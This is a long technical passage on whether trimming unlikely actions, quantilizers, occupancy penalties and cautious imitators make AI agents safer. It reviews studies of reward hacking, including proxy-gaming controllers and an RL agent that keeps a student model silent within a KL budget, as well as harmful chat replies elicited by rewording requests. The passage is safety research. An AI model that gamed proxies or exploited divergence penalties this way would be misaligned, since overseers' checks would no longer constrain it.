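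Trimming raises a plan's probability by a factor of 169 only if the rule removes exactly 5% at each of the 100 steps. Top-p often removes less when the model is confident, and if it removed 1% at each step, the factor would be 2.7. Two plans that were equally likely before trimming can therefore differ in probability by a factor of about 62 afterward. The larger increase goes to the plan with more steps at which the model spreads its probability widely, whether or not that plan is safer.

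### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design, the quantilizer, that also cuts and rescales a distribution but ranks the actions by usefulness. It starts from a base distribution D, such as an estimate of how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by a utility function U, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from that part in proportion to D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an agent that always picks the highest-ranked action D allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), presents the design as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function steers the agent towards good results, and D keeps it away from bizarre ways of getting them.

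Taylor's main result is a limit on how far the quantilizer can depart from D. Let Q(a) be the probability that it takes action a. The proof, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives it, considers three positions in the ranking:

- An action entirely inside the top fraction keeps all its probability, and rescaling divides that by q, so Q(a) = D(a)/q.
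- An action that straddles the cut keeps only part of its probability, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.
- An action below the cut has Q(a) = 0.

No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is a cost that is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. This holds for any cost, including one that the designer never thought of. Top-p trimming is almost a quantilizer whose utility function is the probability itself, and the limit of H/Z for a single choice is the same bound. (The difference is that top-p keeps the whole of the action at the cut.)

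In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee. Suppose a strategy makes some action t times as likely as D does. If all the hidden harm comes from that action, the strategy's expected harm is t times D's. To guarantee at most 1/q times D's expected harm, a strategy must therefore keep t at or below 1/q for every action. The most useful way to do this is to raise the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to that limit and drop the rest. An agent that maximizes utility plus a bonus for likely actions has no such guarantee, because it usually settles on a single action, which might be the harmful one.

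The bound is useful but weak for the disk-space agent. Suppose its utility is the space it frees, and that reformatting frees the most, followed by deleting `old_backup` and then moving files. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top 0.1 of probability, made up of 0.005 for reformatting and 0.095 for deleting the backup. After rescaling, it reformats with probability 0.05 and deletes the backup with probability 0.95. This is a real improvement over a plain maximizer of freed space, which would reformat every time. But the overall chance of harm rises from 8.2% under the base distribution to 62%, which is still within the guaranteed limit of 82%. Trimming the base distribution with top-p at 0.9 first would remove reformatting, but the quantilizer would then delete the backup every time, with a 60% chance of harm.

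The guarantee depends on the average harm under D and assumes nothing about which actions are harmful. If the average harm under D is k, then D(a)·c(a) is at most k for every action, so c(a) is at most k/D(a). In the disk-space example, k is 0.082, which limits the chance of harm to 15% for deleting caches and 68% for deleting `old_backup`. For moving files, asking the user and reformatting, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Low probability here marks actions whose harm isn't limited by the average under D. Some are harmless and others are disastrous, and the quantilizer stays safe by taking none of them much more often than D does.

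By the same reasoning, the guarantee gives little protection when harm is common in D, because the quantilizer inherits that harm and may multiply it. Carey's condition for avoiding this is that a teacher who leaves a rule out of the stated goal must still follow it when demonstrating. Jermyn (2022) concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and adds that it takes a lot of compute for the advantage it brings.

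The proof assumes that an action's unstated effects are never a net benefit, though Carey extends it to cases where unstated benefits have an upper limit. Carey also proves that if unstated benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, every strategy other than D itself can do arbitrarily badly, because it takes some actions less often than D does, and those may be the ones that were preventing disaster. An administrator's occasional question to the user might be such an action. This result applies to a trimmed imitator as much as to a quantilizer.

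Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. The first rewarded a car for staying far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move ahead. The third used the score in a pinball game where a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the stated reward and trained the quantilizers to imitate only the highest-ranked ones.

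Agents trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents on the real aim. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore true of the maximizers, but not of imitation in driving and pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the hopping result can't confirm the theory.

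Long tasks weaken the bound just as they weaken the limit on trimming. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses a whole ten-step plan makes no plan more than 10 times as likely. If it quantilizes each step separately, a plan can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends the idea to multi-step decision problems and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy, but assumes that costs are independent.

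### Similar actions, different outcomes

An agent can end up in unusual situations even if its action at each step is close to an ordinary one. Suppose a reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of making an irreversible mistake, and a deployed policy has a 1% chance. The two differ by less than one percentage point at any one step, but after 100 steps the reference policy has made the mistake in about 10% of runs and the deployed policy in about 63%.

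Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study this problem in reinforcement learning with a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants. In one simulation, a controller gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The trained controller stayed close to the reference policy but was somewhat more likely to give slightly smaller doses. These small shortfalls accumulated, and the patient's glucose usually ended up far outside the healthy range.

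Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare two penalties for departing from the reference policy. The standard penalty, also used to train chat models, compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. The alternative compares the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the share of time it spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. Two controllers that choose doses with nearly the same probabilities in each situation can have very different occupancy measures if one keeps the patient's glucose at dangerous levels.

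The researchers also change the measure of distance, replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a) · ( μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1 )

Here μ belongs to the trained policy and μ₀ to the reference policy. If the trained policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy does, the ratio contributes a factor of 99 to this sum but only 4.6, its logarithm, to the KL divergence. The χ² penalty therefore penalises behaviour that was rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does. A quantilizer that ranks complete plans keeps every such ratio at or below 1/q, which limits χ² to 1/q − 1.

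Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy encounters, and assume it is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) )

for any policy that never does something the reference policy never does. Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6, so a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a true improvement. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee of this kind in general. Their theorem, like Taylor's, doesn't require rare situations to be harmful. It penalizes them because the correlation comes from common situations and says little about the proxy's accuracy in rare ones.

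The experiments compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs with the χ² versions. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
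| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty |

Either penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In traffic, the unpenalized cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The penalty on action probabilities left the glucose and pandemic policies performing about as well as they had at the start, while the occupancy penalty improved both, the glucose controller by a wide margin. In traffic, the two penalties performed similarly. A version of the occupancy penalty that compared only the situations visited, not the actions, scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the penalty on action probabilities.

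These results concern penalties applied during training, and trimming when an action is chosen may behave differently. The reported figure for each penalty also uses the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only the proxy couldn't identify. The comparison is still relevant to trimming because the common sampling rules use only action probabilities in the current context. An occupancy penalty, by contrast, needs an estimate of where the policy's behaviour leads, which Laidlaw and colleagues got by training a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart.

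For a chat model trained on single replies, the two penalties are mathematically equivalent because no further situation follows the reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents trained over several turns or with tools, where an early command can change the situation in which the agent chooses all its later commands.

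## Can a model's small probabilities be trusted?

The calculations so far assumed that the model's probabilities were accurate. Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate, because the data contain few or no examples of the event. Suppose administrators reformat the partition on 0.3% of occasions. A record of 1,000 occasions has about a 5% chance of containing no reformatting at all, so a developer who finds none can't tell whether the rate is 0.3% or zero. The problem is harder for language models because most contexts longer than a few words occur only once in the training data, so nearly all of a model's small probabilities come from generalising across contexts that are similar but not identical to the current one.

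### Tails that are too heavy

Hewitt and colleagues propose that a language model is the true distribution mixed with a little of a nearly uniform one. If they are right, some of the probability in the model's tail is error. They illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution over all words and sampled text from the mixture. The text read normally until the first word from outside the 5-gram counts, then turned into nonsense. The counts had no entry for the new sequence of words, so the uniform distribution supplied the next words too. An agent could go wrong in a similar way if one odd action leads to a situation where its probability estimates are worse.

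The mixture also limits how probable an erroneous token can be. If the smoothing is uniform over 50,000 tokens and makes up at most 20% of the distribution, a token the demonstrator would never produce gets at most 0.2/50,000, or 4 in a million, so any token above that limit is one the demonstrator might produce. Hewitt and colleagues use this reasoning to design η-sampling, a rule whose cut-off is the smaller of a fixed value and one that shrinks as the model spreads its probability more widely. Human readers found long documents written with η-sampling more plausible than those written with earlier rules. The rule assumes that smoothing is weaker where many continuations are possible, which Hewitt and colleagues say is probably their "most tenuous assumption".

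Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a result that doesn't depend on where the smoothing goes. Let d be the demonstrator's distribution and p the model's, and suppose p never falls below e^(−δ) times d for any token. Now take a token i that the demonstrator never produces. The other tokens have a true total of 1, so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) between them, which leaves

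p(i) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

A rule that keeps only tokens with probabilities above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore removes every token that the demonstrator would never produce.

This guarantee is expensive. In the disk-space example, smoothing took 3% of the probability, so no action fell below 97% of its true value and the safe cut-off is 0.03. That removes reformatting, but it also removes asking the user, a genuine action with a probability of 0.015. If the developer knew that the smoothing was uniform, a cut-off of 0.005 would be enough, and asking the user would survive. The cost rises steeply with the size of the error. If the model gives even one genuine token half its true probability, the guaranteed cut-off is 0.5, which leaves at most one token to choose from. (The theorem covers the worst case, where all the misplaced probability lands on a single bad token. Much lower cut-offs can work in practice.)

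A probability threshold can't keep a good token and reject a bad one when the bad token has the higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these errors to the softmax bottleneck. A language model computes its scores from an internal vector with far fewer entries than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so it can't express every distribution. Their alternative rule considers every distribution that an ideally trained model would have approximated with the same output. If all of them give a token a nonzero probability, the token must be genuine, however low the model's probability for it. After the word "Taylor", the rule combined with a threshold rejected some implausible tokens to which GPT-2 XL gave high probabilities and kept plausible ones with lower probabilities. In pilot studies, this combined method beat the threshold rules on open-ended text, but only at settings close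 to always choosing the most likely token.

### Rare sentences that models underestimate

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, 2022) built an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this output and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

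The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The error almost disappeared on the training sentences after about five passes through the data, but it persisted on the fresh sentences. When the models were trained on 30 million sentences, the error fell at first and then levelled off.

LeBrun and colleagues next looked for where the missing probability had gone. They damaged the test sentences step by step, up to 30 times each, by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave too much probability to the badly damaged sentences and to random strings, but not to common sentences.

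Both findings can hold because the tail contains two kinds of token: those the demonstrator rarely uses and those the demonstrator never uses. Suppose the rare tokens account for 5% of the demonstrator's choices in some context. A model might give them only 3% and put the other 2% on tokens the demonstrator never uses, so its tail would still total 5%. Hewitt and colleagues are concerned with the excess probability on the unused tokens, and LeBrun and colleagues found that models give too little to the rare ones.

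Smoothing accounts for part of this shortfall. If it leaves each token in a sentence with 97% of its true probability, a 30-token sentence keeps only 40%. Longer sentences are rarer and lose more, which fits the pattern. But this kind of smoothing doesn't predict a larger loss for the rarer of two equally long sentences. Poor generalisation is probably another cause, since the error nearly vanished on sentences the models had already seen.

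The experiment was limited to models that were small by current standards, and the artificial language they had to learn came from the same family of models. LeBrun and colleagues expect this made the task easier than learning real language, so the errors could be worse in practice, but they add that differences between the two kinds of language may have affected the results. Vieira and colleagues found that a larger, more recent model also gives probability to impossible sequences, but their measurement does not show whether it underestimates rare genuine text.

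The two errors together are worse for trimming than either would be alone. If a model overestimated its whole tail by the same factor, the developer could correct for this by moving the cut-off. Here the error depends on whether an option is genuine, which is what the developer was using the cut-off to determine. A model might underestimate a sensible but unusual precaution and overestimate a garbled command, which brings their probabilities closer together and makes them harder to separate with a cut-off.

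### Unfamiliar inputs that look probable

A developer might instead use probability to detect unfamiliar situations, and have the system stop or hand over control in them. This usually means modelling continuous quantities, such as pixel brightness or the position of a robot's arm. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has a probability of zero, so these models assign each value a density, which is probability per unit of the quantity. One would expect unfamiliar inputs to have low density.

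Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that an image model can give a higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, then measured the density it gave to new CIFAR-10 pictures and to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the new CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.464 and the house numbers scored 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per picture, which means the density was higher for the house numbers by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

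The whole range of scores for house numbers had shifted upwards, so outliers didn't cause the difference. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher scores to handwritten digits. Two other types of model showed the same effect, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. A model trained on house numbers didn't give higher scores to the CIFAR-10 pictures, so the effect runs in only one direction.

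Even a perfect model can assign a higher probability to a strange outcome than to any single normal one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. Yet 100 heads comes up less than once in 30,000 attempts, because there is only one such sequence and there are trillions with about 10 tails. A rule that flags improbable sequences would therefore flag typical results but miss 100 heads.

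Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain the image results similarly in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) Models that give house numbers a high density never generate any, they argue, because probability equals density times volume, and the volume can be tiny. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability into an interval a millionth of a unit wide and spreads the rest over one unit, the density in the narrow interval is about 1,000 times higher, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from it.

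Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a region with almost no volume. This also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. Kamkari and colleagues' detector treats an input as familiar only if its density is high and the model's distribution around it varies in enough independent directions. The detector matched or beat the best existing ones built on the same models.

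Researchers disagree about whether this resolves the question. *Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations, including the complexity of the images and the architecture of the models, and concludes that the fundamental reasons are still unresolved. Researchers were still working on a remedy in 2026 (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*). The later work has shown that density alone isn't a reliable test of familiarity for image models, and that combining it with a second measurement helps.

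### Density depends on the coordinates

For continuous actions there is a further problem, which better training can't fix. Suppose a robot moves its arm one metre, and a developer wants to forbid movements with low density. The developer can describe a movement by its speed v or by its duration t = 1/v. Converting a density from one description to the other requires a correction for how the change stretches or squeezes the scale, which in this case means multiplying by v²:

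p(t) = p(v) · v²

Suppose the density by speed is 1.0 at 0.5 metres per second and 0.2 at 2 metres per second.

| Movement | Density by speed | Density by duration |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: 0.5 m/s, 2 seconds | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fast: 2 m/s, 0.5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule forbids the fast movement if the developer describes movements by speed, and the slow one if the developer describes them by duration. The robot, its behaviour and the model's accuracy are the same in both cases.

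Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even with a perfect model, a reversible change of coordinates can make the densities match practically any scores assigned to the points, including scores that reverse the original ranking. With two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution exactly the same. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a case where a search for low-density events fails after a change of coordinates.

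Le Lan and Dinh accept the objection that engineers don't choose coordinates to deceive a detector, but reply that someone still chose them, usually for another purpose. Camera makers, for instance, tune their sensors without considering whether the resulting pixel values suit a density test. A density threshold may work well in a suitable coordinate system, but the developer needs to know something about the anomalies to tell which systems are suitable.

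Two quantities stay the same when the coordinates change. One is the probability of a whole region, such as "all movements faster than 1.5 metres per second", though someone has to choose the regions. The other is the ratio of two densities at the same point, because changing coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio of an input's likelihoods under two sources is in theory the best test of which source it came from. But nobody has the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so researchers use stand-ins such as a general-purpose model or a uniform distribution.

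A plain density threshold amounts to a ratio test that assumes anomalies are spread uniformly over whatever coordinates the developer uses. To detect dangerous actions, the developer would have to replace that uniform distribution with one that describes how dangerous actions are distributed. The developer would already need to know a good deal about harm to do this, but low probability was appealing because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

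Discrete choices, such as tokens, have no densities, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar problem arises from how people divide them up. The probability of a message depends on the tokenization, the language, and the number of available wordings.

### What an imitator can't rule out

The errors described so far come from imperfect training or a poor choice of measure. Cohen and colleagues show why even an ideal imitator keeps assigning some unwanted actions a positive probability, however much data it is trained on, and how small a penalty an optimiser incurs for exploiting them.

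Their ideal imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, with each hypothesis written as a program. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and the imitator updates the weights as it sees more of the demonstrator's behaviour.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
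2. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator and add a clause to it: "once E has happened, follow the reward-seeking policy instead". Suppose the clause takes 20 extra bits to write.
3. The amended hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, about one in a million.
4. Until E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
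5. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least about a one-in-a-million chance of being what the demonstrator would do next.

A probability of one in a million may be low enough for safety when an imitator acts on its own, but it may not be when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from that imitator. Following the reward-seeking policy adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of KL divergence in total. After a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator updates towards the amended hypothesis and predicts more of the same, so further actions of that kind add almost nothing to the penalty. The agent can then continue indefinitely.

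The argument needs both E and the policy to be simple, since a complicated clause would take more bits. The policy can be simple, because "Maximise the sum of the rewards" is a short instruction. Simple events that could serve as E run out as training data grows, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

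Trimming unlikely tokens at each step would stop the switch if it depended on a single one-in-a-million token, but not if the agent spread the improbability over many moderately likely tokens, as in the ten-step plan earlier.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent from Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original Mixtral as the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. They capped the agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A cap of 10 nats still allows the agent to routinely show a behaviour that the original model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations.

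The agent learned to send empty replies, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5, a score the agent could get reliably and quickly. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then added almost no divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at keeping the student quiet. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, although the average divergence per token was lower. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

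Cohen and colleagues guess, without measuring the training data, that a teacher repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copied.

The experiment was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It also leaves part of the theory untested. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it earns the most reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons, though it probably did earn the most reward. The teacher was also merely rude, which is far from dangerous. The experiment does support the proposed mechanism, which is that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns very low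 probability, and make it routine within a fairly tight limit on divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference model as a remedy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It keeps a set of the leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

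In the disk-space example, suppose two hypotheses fit the records equally well but disagree, mainly about whether administrators ever reformat the partition. The agent's original distribution is the average of the two.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete caches | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Delete old logs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Delete `old_backup` | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
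| Move files | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Ask the user | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Reformat | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.02 |

The cautious imitator never reformats the partition on its own initiative, because under one credible hypothesis administrators never do. It still asks the user as often as before, because the probability of asking is the same under each hypothesis. Unlike trimming, this method distinguishes an action known to be rare from one that may not belong in the distribution.

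If the true description of the demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability. Let d(a) be that probability and θ the chance of asking. The imitator takes action a on its own with a probability of at most d(a), and gets it from the demonstrator with a probability of θ·d(a), so

total probability of a ≤ (1 + θ) · d(a)

An action that the demonstrator never takes keeps a probability of zero. With θ at 0.02, a plan of 100 steps can become at most 1.02¹⁰⁰ (about 7) times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. The method also fixes the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, because any policy within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is within the same divergence of the demonstrator. This isn't true of an ordinary imitator.

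The number of questions depends on how many hypotheses the imitator takes seriously. A hypothesis belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Let w be the weight that the true hypothesis has at the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the truth stays in the leading set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, and that, with |A| available actions,

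expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because this total is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. But the bound on the total is discouragingly large. With six actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 14 trillion, and the truth stays in the set with a probability of at least 90%. Raising that 90% to 99.9% means dividing α by 100, which makes the bound a million times larger.

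Another theorem in the paper shows that an event that is unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the world responds in the same way to both. But the theorem's upper limit on the imitator's chance of causing the event falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. Over 1,000 steps, with the same six actions and the same w and α, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below roughly 1 in 10^1,000,000.

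A small simulation did far better than these bounds. The demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, and each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no features. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses about the clients' tastes. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or 1.5% of the time. Most steps involved no client, so this was about 4% of client requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The task was favourable because the clients' tastes never changed and the true description was among the hypotheses.

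Real demonstrators won't match any hypothesis exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave that case open. The ideal version is also impossible to compute, and they know of no leading language model built on this principle. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis. Someone must also be available to answer the questions.

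Even a perfect version would still delete `old_backup` 12% of the time. Administrators do this under both hypotheses, and the imitator's safeguard applies only to uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, not to whether the action is harmful.

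## Does trimming make a chat model's answers safer?

An imitator repeats its demonstrator's ordinary harmful actions, however accurate its probabilities are. Developers of chat models usually add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This makes harmful replies improbable even if they were common in the text the model first learned from. So if trimming reduces harm anywhere, it should do so in these models.

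### Harmful replies that turn up once in thousands

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five open chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without using tricks to get past the models' refusals. For each request, they generated one reply by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, and 10,000 by random sampling at temperature 1. A separate model then judged which replies were harmful.

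| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For many requests, then, a harmful reply was possible but rare. This is the best evidence that harm can sit in the tail.

Greedy decoding is also the strictest form of trimming, the same as top-k with k set to 1, so it is tempting to read the two columns as harm with and without trimming. But they measure different things. If each reply to a request has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is

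1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1 in 2,000 and K at 10,000, this is over 99%. Suppose 74% of the requests had that value of p and the rest had no chance of a harmful reply. A user who asked once would then get a harmful reply 0.037% of the time, compared with 1.6% for greedy decoding. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are therefore compatible with random sampling being safer for a user who asks once. Angell and colleagues did not test trimming, so their comparison can't show what effect it would have.

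The judge's errors also matter more when it checks 10,000 replies per request. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests whose replies are all safe. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than once in 10,000 replies on Olmo's output, but its error rate could differ for other models.

Angell and colleagues judged whole replies, whereas the usual sampling rules trim individual tokens. As with the ten-step plan described earlier, a very improbable reply can survive trimming if each of its tokens is fairly likely. In one pair of examples from Llama-3.1-8B, a refusal began with "I can't provide information" and a harmful reply to the same request began with "I can provide you with". The replies differ at the second word, where a trimming rule might have caught the difference. The researchers don't report token probabilities,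 so it isn't clear how often trimming would do so.

### Rewording the request

Counting harmful replies is impractical when the chance is one in several million. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which draws replies from a second, less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. If the original model gives a reply x with probability p(x), and the second model gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k replies is

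chance of harm ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. A harmful reply that the original model is a million times less likely to give counts as one millionth of a reply. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The smallest estimates lie far beyond what 10,000 direct samples can check.

The researchers then had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around the refusals. One request asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Phi-4's chance rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

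These values are extreme because the researchers estimated the risk of 25 paraphrases and picked the worst. Wording still mattered when they sampled replies directly. With 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Trimming can therefore remove a harmful reply when it is rare but keep it when rewording the request makes it common. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B chooses between refusing and complying at a single token. With the original wording of the xenophobia request, it complies once in 8 million replies, so top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 would both remove the harmful option. With the worst paraphrase, refusal would have a probability of 0.72 and compliance 0.28. Both rules would then keep compliance, since refusal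 alone would fall short of top-p's 0.95 and min-p's threshold would be 0.072.

Angell and colleagues point out that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce about one harmful reply a day. Four requests a day, each with a 0.28 chance, would produce slightly more. Unless requests with such a high chance of harm are extremely rare, they account for most of the harmful replies users receive, and trimming hardly affects them.

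The text a model has already written can matter as much as the user's wording. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model complied with 70.9% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT when it reasoned first, but only 3.1% when the researchers switched the reasoning off.

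### Changing the sampling settings

Experiments that vary the sampling settings give more direct evidence. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two reasoning models, the same seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and one with eight billion parameters. A request counted as safe only if all its sampled replies, normally five, were safe. For the smaller model, the share of safe requests fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect on safety.

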